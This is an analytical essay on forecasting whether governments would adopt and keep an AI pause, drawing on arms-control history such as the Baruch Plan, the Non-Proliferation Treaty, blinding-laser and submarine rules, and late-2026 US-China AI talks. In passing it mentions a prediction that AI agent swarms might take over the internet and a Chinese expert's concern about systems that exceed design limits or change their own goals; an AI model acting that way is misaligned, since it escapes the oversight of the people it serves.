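# Forecasting how governments would behave under an AI pause from past arms control, export bans and technology moratoria

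## What an AI pause would ask of governments

An AI pause is a halt or cap on training or deploying AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, which governments order at home or agree on among themselves. No government has ordered one. Anyone forecasting whether governments would adopt a pause, and how they would behave under it, has to reason from past episodes such as the nuclear treaties, the ban on biological weapons, the Cold War rules that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc, and cases in which scientists or legislators stopped a line of research. Supporters and opponents of a pause both draw on these episodes, often on the same ones.

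Proposals for a pause mostly work by controlling compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the idea among forecasters and activists who all thought AI dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they roughly agreed on how a pause would work, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. Participating governments would ban "frontier" models, for example any that took more compute to train than OpenAI's GPT-4, and would either leave smaller models alone or regulate them. They would monitor high-performance chips to police their own companies, and would use a ban on chip exports and the usual diplomatic pressure against countries that stayed out. A pause drafted in late 2026 would need a different threshold, because GPT-4 dates from 2023, but the rest of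 the design has not changed much.

### One country, two rivals, or many states

A single country can pause alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for something close to this on 30 November 2026. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he urged the US Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train the next ones, and to let the government halt any model too powerful to contain easily. Such a law needs no other country's agreement, but it uses up the country's lead. Some participants in the 2023 debate favoured a "surgical" pause, in which a leader on the verge of dangerous AI, with its rival two years behind, stops for just under two years, spends the time on safety research and still finishes first. Nobody knows with confidence how close dangerous AI is or how large the lead is. Mahmood (2026), in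 *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, cites estimates that US laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, a US pause of much more than a year would give China the lead.

An agreement between the United States and China would loosen that limit, because neither country would gain on the other while both paused. Each government would then depend on the other's good faith or on its own ability to detect cheating.

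The widest form is a treaty among many states, with controls on those that refuse to join, because a pause creates rewards for staying outside it. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that illegal laboratories in pausing countries would rent computing power abroad, that the least cautious researchers would join companies in non-pausing countries, and that the governments of those countries would invest heavily to get ahead. David Manheim, who argued for a pause, wanted members to restrict chip sales to a country only if it neither cooperated with their regulators nor set up its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Belrose quoted, went as far as calling for airstrikes on rogue data centres. These proposals involve very different levels of coercion, so a forecast about "a treaty" ought to specify the level.

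Delays by companies differ from pauses ordered by governments. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January. No government ordered that delay, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

### Five questions in place of one

"Would governments pause?" is hard to forecast because it bundles together several events. Governments have signed agreements and broken them, and a halt can hold perfectly for a year and then collapse. It is easier to ask:

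1. Would the rival powers agree to limits at all?
2. How soon would they agree?
3. Would they comply, or carry on in secret?
4. Would the countries that supply the technology keep it from outsiders?
5. How long would the halt last?

The people who want a pause think little time remains, so they would need governments to agree quickly. In September Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. On that view, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate is nearly the same as no treaty, even though historians would later record it as an agreement.

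Governments that cannot see directly whether others are complying depend on verification, the means of checking that parties keep an agreement, such as inspections, satellites and declarations. Verification guards against breakout, in which a party returns to the restricted activity, openly or in secret, fast enough to gain an advantage. AI is awkward to verify because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A data centre that serves office software can also train a military model. War on the Rocks (2026), an outlet on defence and strategy, lists two obstacles that follow from this: cheating is hard to detect, and governments are unwilling to disclose what their systems can do. These obstacles compound each other because a government would have to reveal information about its systems to reassure a rival that it isn't cheating.

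The supply question concerns export controls, which ban sales of a technology to other countries or require a license for them. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, for competitive and military reasons unrelated to a pause. Under a pause, export controls would have to cover every country outside the agreement and remain effective for as long as the pause lasted.

Participants in the 2023 debate had opposite worries about how long a pause would last. Matthew Barnett feared that it might never end, and cited moratoria (halts declared as temporary) that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Others expected a pause to become less effective over time because chips improve and training methods become more efficient. A model that needs a large, visible data centre in one decade may need very little hardware in a later one. If governments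 lift the pause after chips have improved, developers can also advance all at once instead of in steps, a problem the debaters called compute overhang.

The relevant questions depend on the form of the pause. For a country that stops alone, the first three do not apply, except that it must still police its own companies. Its forecast depends mostly on duration, since political pressure to resume will grow as rivals catch up. A US-China deal needs favourable answers on agreement, timing and secret compliance. The wide treaty needs favourable answers on all five, so it is the least likely form to succeed in full, but it is the only one that deals with outsiders.

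### Where Washington and Beijing stand in late 2026

In 2026, pressure for a slowdown has come largely from the companies that build AI. On 12 September Amodei published an essay with three proposals: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on safety standards, and more international cooperation. He said he aimed to manage the pace of development, not halt it, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the general call. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further and argued for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

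The day after Amodei's September essay, President Trump played down the idea of government action to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first and second essays. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs large laboratories can absorb and small ones cannot.

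Congress may act on its own. According to The Business Times, the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The measures closest to passage, however, are tighter chip export rules, which Amodei supports. Lawmakers are negotiating them as part of a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year.

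Those export rules are a large part of Beijing's objection. In his September essay, Amodei called for cooperating with China on pacing while continuing to limit its access to chips. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, from Beijing's point of view, what cooperation on safety would consist of while Washington restricts access to compute.

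Chinese experts repeated the rejection after the November essays. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that development came before everything else. He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* adds that the speakers favoured working with the United States on safety risks. They are advisers and academics who do not set policy, but their remarks suggest that Chinese officials would find a narrow ban on self-modifying systems easier to discuss than a cap on compute.

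The US and Chinese governments do have a dialogue on AI. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. It did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstanding, and exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

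Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, and insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the agreement in a written statement. Neither has explained how it would monitor compliance. In its own summary of the meeting, Beijing called in general terms for coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

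The meeting did not produce a limit on training or deploying any system, and it did not settle the incident channel. The White House had presented the channel as agreed in September, but two months later The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it as something the sides had agreed in principle to explore, with its scope and operation unclear. Three days before the meeting, the Trump administration had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced US chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, in Miami.

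### Why the dialogue is not arms control

Arms control agreements limit how states develop, possess, test or use a weapon. The September arrangements set no such limits. War on the Rocks argues that they would not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between them, and they have no provisions for verification or enforcement. They are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and maintain communication so that neither starts a conflict by accident.

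The Cold War model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. It led in 1987 to an agreement on permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises. This is a good record for a modest measure, but each step added communication without limiting any weapons. Governments can also easily abandon such measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information on its forces that it had promised under another such arrangement, the Vienna Document.

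The dialogue is weak evidence that rivals would agree to limits, since two governments that cannot discuss AI at all are unlikely to restrict it together. War on the Rocks is doubtful about the next step. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in replacing it. Uncertainty about how much military advantage AI will bring also gives them a reason to avoid commitments.

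### The same history on both sides

In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that nuclear weapons proved a pause was impossible, because many countries had built them. Manheim saw grounds for hope in the same history. He said that some arms treaties had succeeded and that international cooperation had reduced the number of countries that acquired the bomb. He also cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning as encouraging examples.

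Both men had the facts right, but they judged the record against different baselines. Monroe compared it with a world in which no further state gets the weapon, and Manheim with one in which nobody tries to stop states from getting it. Manheim wrote afterwards that Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to reach than he had argued, though not that it would take a string of near-miracles.

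Mahmood has since argued that every bilateral treaty on strategic arms was either signed by countries already at parity or accepted by a weaker side that had concluded it could not win and preferred to lock in its disadvantage. He reports that some US policymakers want to stretch the American lead to as much as two years before they negotiate with China over AI. If treaties depend on parity, that plan postpones an agreement. Its advocates are betting that China, as the weaker side, will settle early because it expects worse terms later. Mahmood's rule covers only treaties between two powers, so it does not apply to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives different duties to states with and without nuclear weapons. The forecast depends considerably on whether that treaty counts as a precedent for an AI pause.

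## Choosing past cases and weighing them

The choice of past cases can determine a forecast before anyone weighs the evidence. Monroe and Manheim drew opposite lessons from the nuclear record, but both assumed that past cases help predict what governments will do. That assumption is not obviously true.

### Do analogies predict decisions?

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested that assumption on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. For each conflict, they wrote a description of at most two pages and listed three to six possible endings. Some experts picked an ending without following a set procedure. Others used a procedure called structured analogies. They described as many similar cases as they could, listed the similarities and differences, rated each case's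 similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the possible endings. Green and Armstrong then used the ending matched to the case each expert had rated most similar as that expert's forecast, a rule they had set beforehand.

The reasoning is that experts often know useful things that they fail to apply. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli schools. The team expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects, and he recalled that about 40 percent of such teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. The expert already had a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to the one at hand) and a base rate (how often an outcome occurred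 within it), but he didn't use either until Kahneman asked him about similar projects.

In the experiment, forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts using their own judgment and 28 percent for random guessing. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. They did best in the only dispute between states, in which neighbours had moved troops to their border and one threatened to bomb the other's dam. In that dispute, 92 percent of the forecasts made with analogies were right, compared with 50 percent of the unaided forecasts. This is encouraging for forecasting arms control, but the evidence is only 20 forecasts of one dispute.

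Some of the detailed results matter more for an AI pause than the average does. The forecasts were right 38 percent of the time when experts could think of only one similar case and 56 percent when they could think of two or more. Green and Armstrong also asked the experts for their own predictions at the end of the exercise. In the 22 instances where the prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, it was right 25 percent of the time, while the fixed rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45 percent of the time, so a forecaster who collects cases carefully and then follows instinct loses much of the benefit.

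The method may help less with forecasts about AI. Green and Armstrong did not randomly assign experts to methods, and people who can recall several relevant cases may know more to begin with. Accuracy was 49 percent for cases that the experts or people close to them had lived through, but 37 percent for cases they knew from third-party accounts, which is how nearly everyone forecasting an AI pause knows the nuclear treaties. Even 46 percent accuracy means the method was wrong more often than right, so past cases can justify adjusting a probability but not being sure of the result.

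Role-playing may work better than analogies for some parts of the forecast. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, structured analogies were right 45 percent of the time and simulated interaction, in which people play the parties to a conflict, was right 62 percent of the time. A good role-play might therefore predict a particular round of talks between Washington and Beijing better than past cases would. But ten years of compliance would be much harder to role-play, and the questions about cheating and duration depend on what happens over years.

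### How leaders misuse precedents

Green and Armstrong suspect that people who use analogies without any structure look for one that supports what they already expect, and then stop. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, based on a comparison with Milford Haven, the British port it considered most similar, and looked no further. But the port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with a young treaty, because one that has held for five years is good evidence about five-year agreements but not about permanent ones.

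Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) uses declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study how the United States decided to intervene in Vietnam. Historians had long wondered whether leaders reason from precedents or only cite them to defend decisions they have already made. Khong argues that they do reason from them, and that three analogies can account for the American choices: the Korean War; the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. He also finds that policymakers often use analogies poorly, and draws on cognitive psychology to explain why.

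If Khong is right, forecasters have a second reason to care about precedents, because the ones that officials in Washington and Beijing cite are evidence about what they will do, even when the comparison is bad. Officials who see a situation as another Munich will behave differently from officials who see it as another Dien Bien Phu. The *Global Times* also chose an analogy when it called Amodei's September essay a Cold War playbook. In that analogy, export controls are a weapon and an offer of cooperation is a trick.

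In a related study of American decisions, *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May classified analogies by their allure. *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015) reproduces their account of one they called "irresistible". When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, everyone in Washington saw the 1930s happening again and agreed that aggression had to be resisted. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May supported Truman's initial decision to send troops but thought he habitually drew false analogies. A poor analogy can therefore lead to a defensible decision, which makes it hard for leaders to learn that they reason badly. In dealing with Cuba, by contrast, Carter administration officials forgot the relevant history altogether.

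Neustadt and May's remedy, as Small Wars Journal describes it, is that decision makers should first separate what is Known, Unclear and Presumed, and then list the Likenesses and Differences between the present and any precedent they are considering. For an AI pause, the expiry of New START without a successor is Known, and the size of the American lead over China is Unclear. The claims that Beijing would cheat on a compute cap and that it would comply if Washington did are both Presumed. In much of the argument over a pause, people present presumptions like these as known facts.

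### Coding the cases

A forecaster should begin by defining the outcome. "Governments agree to a pause" is too vague to score, because some people would count a joint statement on AI safety and others would not. A usable version specifies the parties, the activity, the deadline and the duration, such as "the United States and China both stop training models above a stated amount of compute by the end of 2028, and neither resumes for two years." Agreement, timing, secret compliance, supply and duration each need a separate outcome, because the same historical case can succeed on one and fail on another.

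The forecaster should next list the past cases, before looking up how they ended. The outcomes of the best-known treaties will already be familiar, but a rule for inclusion limits how much that knowledge biases the selection. One possible rule is to include every formal proposal since 1899 for rival powers to limit a technology that at least one of them was developing, even the proposals that hardly anyone remembers.

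Each case then gets the same five questions:

- Were the parties rivals or allies, and did they face other threats?
- How much military value did the technology seem to have?
- How easily could each party check what the others were doing?
- Did the parties have a substitute that did much the same job?
- How long did they intend the limit to last, and how long did it last?

Past cases that look alike can differ in whether the government faced a strong rival. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes two early attempts to restrict guns. Japan's rulers almost completely abandoned firearms for about 250 years after 1607. In England, Henry VIII limited gun ownership to the rich in 1523 but reversed the policy in 1543, when he went to war with France. Japan had weak neighbours and no serious foreign threat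 for most of that time, so its example is weak evidence of what the United States would do with China close behind.

The answer on military value has to reflect what governments believed when they made the decision, and hindsight distorts this answer more than any other. In 1899 European states banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but both sides used gas in the First World War. In the Second World War the major powers held large stocks and used almost none of them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference mainly by the fact that governments knew in 1939, but not in 1915, that gas would not dramatically change a battle. Anyone who codes gas as nearly useless in 1899 is therefore using what governments learned from the First World War to predict whether the ban would hold in that war.

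Related treaties are not independent evidence, so a forecaster can't give each one full weight. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control path-dependent, meaning that one successful agreement makes a similar one more likely. Many of the same organisations campaigned for the landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munitions ban of 2008, and the first probably made the second possible. Failures can also share a cause. The treaties that limited missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe all broke down after the Cold War. Scharre and Lamberth attribute all three breakdowns to the end of a world with only two great powers, so together they are closer to one failure than to three.

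A forecaster can group treaties that share a cause and give each group a total weight of one. In Scharre and Lamberth's list of historical attempts, eight entries concern poison, gas or germs. One of them, an ancient Hindu prohibition on poisoned arrows, has no known result. Of the other seven, six went reasonably well and one failed. Counted separately, the seven add six successes to a tally, but as a group they add six-sevenths of one success. Forecasters have to form the groups before looking at outcomes, because knowing the results could tempt them to merge the failures and count the successes separately.

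Forecasters who weight past cases by similarity can rely on the closest one or average many. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all the analogies their experts supplied, and the pooled forecasts were right 39 or 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the single closest case. The test covered only eight conflicts, too few to settle the question, but the result fits their finding that experts who thought of several cases did better than those who thought of one. It seems useful to search widely and then rely mainly on the closest case.

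### Two lists of past restraint

Scharre and Lamberth's list of 44 entries is a convenient place to start. It ranges from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions and gives a verdict on each entry. Some entries combine several treaties, and two describe tacit restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs.

They explain the results with two factors. The first is whether states want arms control, which depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. Horror includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political or military balance. Usefulness counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers have kept them because no other weapon can replace them. The second factor is whether a limit is feasible, which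 depends on whether its terms are clear, whether states can comply, whether they can check on one another, and how many must agree. They think a limit's legal form matters very little, since states have broken binding treaties in wartime and have also kept to informal understandings for decades, mostly because they feared an enemy would respond in kind if they didn't.

Scharre and Lamberth's framework is sensible, but they developed it from the same cases it explains, so its good fit to those cases does not show how well it would predict new ones. Military value is also open to interpretation, and when a ban fails, it is easy to conclude that the weapon must have been valuable. Recording judgments of military value before the result is known would make the framework easier to prove wrong.

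Of the 41 entries with a known result, 26 count as successes or close to it, six failed, and the other nine had mixed results, lasted only briefly or later collapsed. That success rate is not a base rate for an AI pause, because most of the entries restrict how armies use a weapon, where they may put it or how many they may own, while an AI pause would restrict development. Only five entries explicitly restrict development: the nuclear-free zones and the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. All five were judged favourably. But the landmine ban received that verdict even though the United States, Russia and China had not joined it, and a compute treaty without the United States and China would be worth very little.

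Some verdicts are also out of date. Scharre and Lamberth judged the series of US-Russian limits on strategic weapons a success in 2022, when New START was still in force. The series has since ended, which a forecaster relying on their list today would miss.

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), published in Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons designed to spread "death dust". Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. AI Impacts, a research group, has compiled similar case studies from civilian science.

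The nuclear programmes are the most useful cases because we can count the governments that considered the bomb and work out what share gave it up. Nobody knows how many other alarming weapons governments considered and then built. Maas chose his cases because restraint occurred in them, so their number doesn't show how common restraint is, but they do refute the claim that governments always build whatever they can.

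Many of Maas's examples have little to do with danger. France abandoned hovertrains because of conflicts of interest among the elite, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas acknowledges that in some cases officials thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, in others they were fighting among themselves, and only in a few did they stop because of risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. Those few are the cases that resemble an AI pause. He expects restraint to be harder for AI, partly because the abandoned projects often had no profitable uses before they were finished.

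### What the lists leave out

Both lists suffer from selection bias, but in opposite directions. This bias arises when the way cases were picked is related to how they turned out.

A list made up mostly of signed treaties leaves out proposals that never became treaties. Scharre and Lamberth do include some failures, such as an attempt to ban submarines, but their case histories mention others that the list omits. States drew up rules for air warfare in 1923 but never adopted them. In 1932, 31 nations met in Geneva to discuss limits on the size of armies and failed to agree. NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent the 1970s and much of the 1980s in fruitless talks on conventional forces. The list also omits the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. If governments considered twenty limits, signed five and kept four, a list of treaties would show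 an 80 percent success rate, but someone forecasting at the time of each proposal would need the success rate for all proposals, which is only 20 percent. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception and that states usually compete without any limits.

A list of signed treaties can help predict whether rivals will comply with an agreement, but not whether they will sign one, since every case on the list was signed. Even predictions about compliance can be misleading, because governments prefer to sign limits they expect to find tolerable. Scharre and Lamberth observe that many successful agreements cover weapons that were not particularly effective. Good compliance on those weapons would not predict compliance with a pause that governments accepted reluctantly, under public pressure, on a technology they considered decisive.

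Quietly abandoned projects bias the record the other way. Maas argues that a new weapon or a broken treaty makes news and is remembered, while a project that never got past planning ends up as a footnote or leaves no public trace. When such a project comes to light, people tend to assume that it was impractical and that officials would otherwise have raced to build it. He concludes that the known cases of restraint are probably an undercount. This is plausible, but nobody can say how large the undercount is, and the missing cases presumably include many projects that officials dropped because they were impractical.

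The biases affect different forms of a pause, so they do not simply cancel out. Missing proposals matter most for a US-China deal or a wide treaty, where the outcome is in doubt, and they make such an agreement look likelier than it is. Unrecorded cancellations are mostly one government's decisions about its own project, so they matter for a pause by a single country. They suggest that governments stop on their own more often than the public record shows.

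### Blinding lasers and submarines

The ban on blinding lasers shows how much a verdict on a past case depends on what counts as success. In the early 1990s, governments worried that armies would soon be able to field lasers that permanently blind soldiers. In 1995 the parties to a treaty on excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapons added a protocol prohibiting laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily.

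The limits on submarines were much older and concerned civilian shipping. Under the customary law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant vessel before attacking it, and could sink it only after providing for the safety of the crew. States wrote rules for naval warfare in 1907 without mentioning submarines, but in 1930 and 1936 they stated explicitly that submarines must also follow the customary rules on attacking merchant ships.

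| Question | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals or allies? | Many states, rivals among them | Rival naval powers, later at war |
| Military value as seen at the time | Some, for a narrow purpose | Modest in 1899, very high from 1915 |
| Ease of checking | No inspections; secret development possible, wide use hard to hide | Sinkings easy to observe, blame often disputed |
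| Substitutes | Dazzlers and ordinary weapons | None that kept the advantage of surprise |
| Duration | Adopted in 1995, still holding in 2022 | Months in the First World War, weeks in the Second |

Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if it restrains what states do in development, production, deployment or use. By that definition, the laser ban succeeded, because many militaries could have built the weapon but none had fielded it as of 2022.

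Under a stricter definition, a ban succeeds only if it changes what governments would have done without it. The blinding laser ban's success is doubtful by this definition, since armies gave up very little. Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers would have had military value, but they also say the ban held partly because it was so narrow. If success means stopping a line of technology, governments did not even attempt it, because the ban let work on military lasers continue. A general AI pause would have to meet something like this last standard. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth use, argued in 2015 that the laser ban was a poor precedent even for a ban on autonomous weapons.

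The laser ban is a better precedent for a narrower agreement. Scharre and Lamberth think that early bans on new technologies work best when they address a weapon's purpose, because technical details soon go out of date. Gao Wen's narrow ban on self-modifying systems would be of this type. The laser ban therefore belongs in the reference class for forecasting a ban like Gao's, but probably not for forecasting a cap on compute.

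Scharre and Lamberth code submarines as a failure, but German submarines kept to the rules at the start of the First World War. The rules required a submarine to give up its stealth and surface to warn a merchant ship, which could then ram it or open fire. A submarine also had no room for a captured crew. Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913 and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. After Britain effectively blockaded Germany in November 1914, Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles and began to sink merchant ships without warning. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people, 128 of them Americans.

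American protests then had some effect. In August 1915 Germany ordered its commanders not to sink passenger ships without warning, and attacks on merchant ships fell off for the rest of the year. Periods of attack and restraint alternated through 1916, until Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. Restraint broke down faster in the next war. Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war, and within weeks Germany was making exceptions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

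Whether the submarine rules of 1930 and 1936 succeeded depends on the test, because governments signed them but the rules failed completely in wartime. A pause can also be judged over a shorter period. Germany's lull in submarine attacks in late 1915 lasted about four months, longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has asked of developers. By that standard, Germany managed a pause while at war, under pressure from the neutral United States, which it did not want to fight. It resumed once it believed that unrestricted attacks might break the stalemate.

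Proposals to ban submarines altogether failed by any definition. Russia suggested a ban in 1899, when most delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, and the conference voted it down. Britain proposed one in 1921 and 1922, and France and others refused. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that a complete ban might have held where the rules of conduct did not, because "no submarines" is clearer than a rule about warnings. They may be right, but governments never accepted a complete ban, and a forecaster who looks only at signed treaties would miss that.

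A cap on frontier training resembles the submarine rules more than the laser ban, since rivals would be giving up something they value and have no good substitute for. Two differences make the comparison less discouraging. The submarine rules had to hold in wartime, when the pressure to break them was greatest, and Scharre and Lamberth note that states have kept to complicated limits in peacetime when only two parties had to agree. It was also nearly impossible for a submarine to obey the rules without endangering itself, whereas a company can stop a training run safely. But the military value of a technology can change after an agreement is made. In 1899 delegates had no idea how important submarines would become, and within two decades submarines mattered so much that no rule about them held. Governments that agree to an AI pause would also be guessing at the future military value of what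 they are limiting.

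## Whether rival powers agree to limits: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1946 the atomic bomb's importance was clear, because it had destroyed two cities the year before. Only the United States had it, and under the Baruch Plan American officials offered to give it up if other governments accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused. By 1968 the two governments had written the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and nearly every country has since joined it. Anyone who uses the nuclear record to forecast an AI pause has to explain both the refusal and the treaty.

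### From Bohr to Baruch

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the first appeal for limits in 1944, before the bomb had been built. He met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and start negotiating, since he expected an arms race otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

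Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, took up the idea in September 1944. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific knowledge and setting up international inspections. In November 1945 Bush proposed a plan to do this in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit inspectors and exchange information about their uranium and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had been a hardliner, but he adopted a version of the plan after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets.

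In Moscow that December, Soviet diplomats surprised Byrnes by accepting a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, their one condition was that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where most members leaned towards the United States.

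Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out an American policy. Its technical advisers, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. Their report of March 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity. Countries would keep research and power stations, which the authority would license and inspect. This would have simplified checking, since any uranium mine under national control would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

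The advisers also wanted the authority's plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have all of them if the system collapsed. They left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that punishment must be "immediate, swift, and sure" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). The Department of Energy describes enforcement as his one major change, but Zaidi and Dafoe list others, including a larger role for private mining companies and a survey of Soviet resources as the first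 step. The survey was probably the worst of these for Moscow, because the United States would have learned where the Soviet uranium was before giving up much, and could then have abandoned the plan.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing a ban on making, holding or using atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. They would discuss checks on compliance afterwards, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection first, while Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm first.

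Neither side changed its position in the next six months. In October a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The one apparent concession came after a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that its position looked like opposition to any verification at all. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, got Stalin's approval to propose special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that Molotov wanted these bodies inside the Security Council system. He was responding to American criticism that the Soviet proposals ignored international control, so the offer is weak evidence that Stalin wanted a deal.

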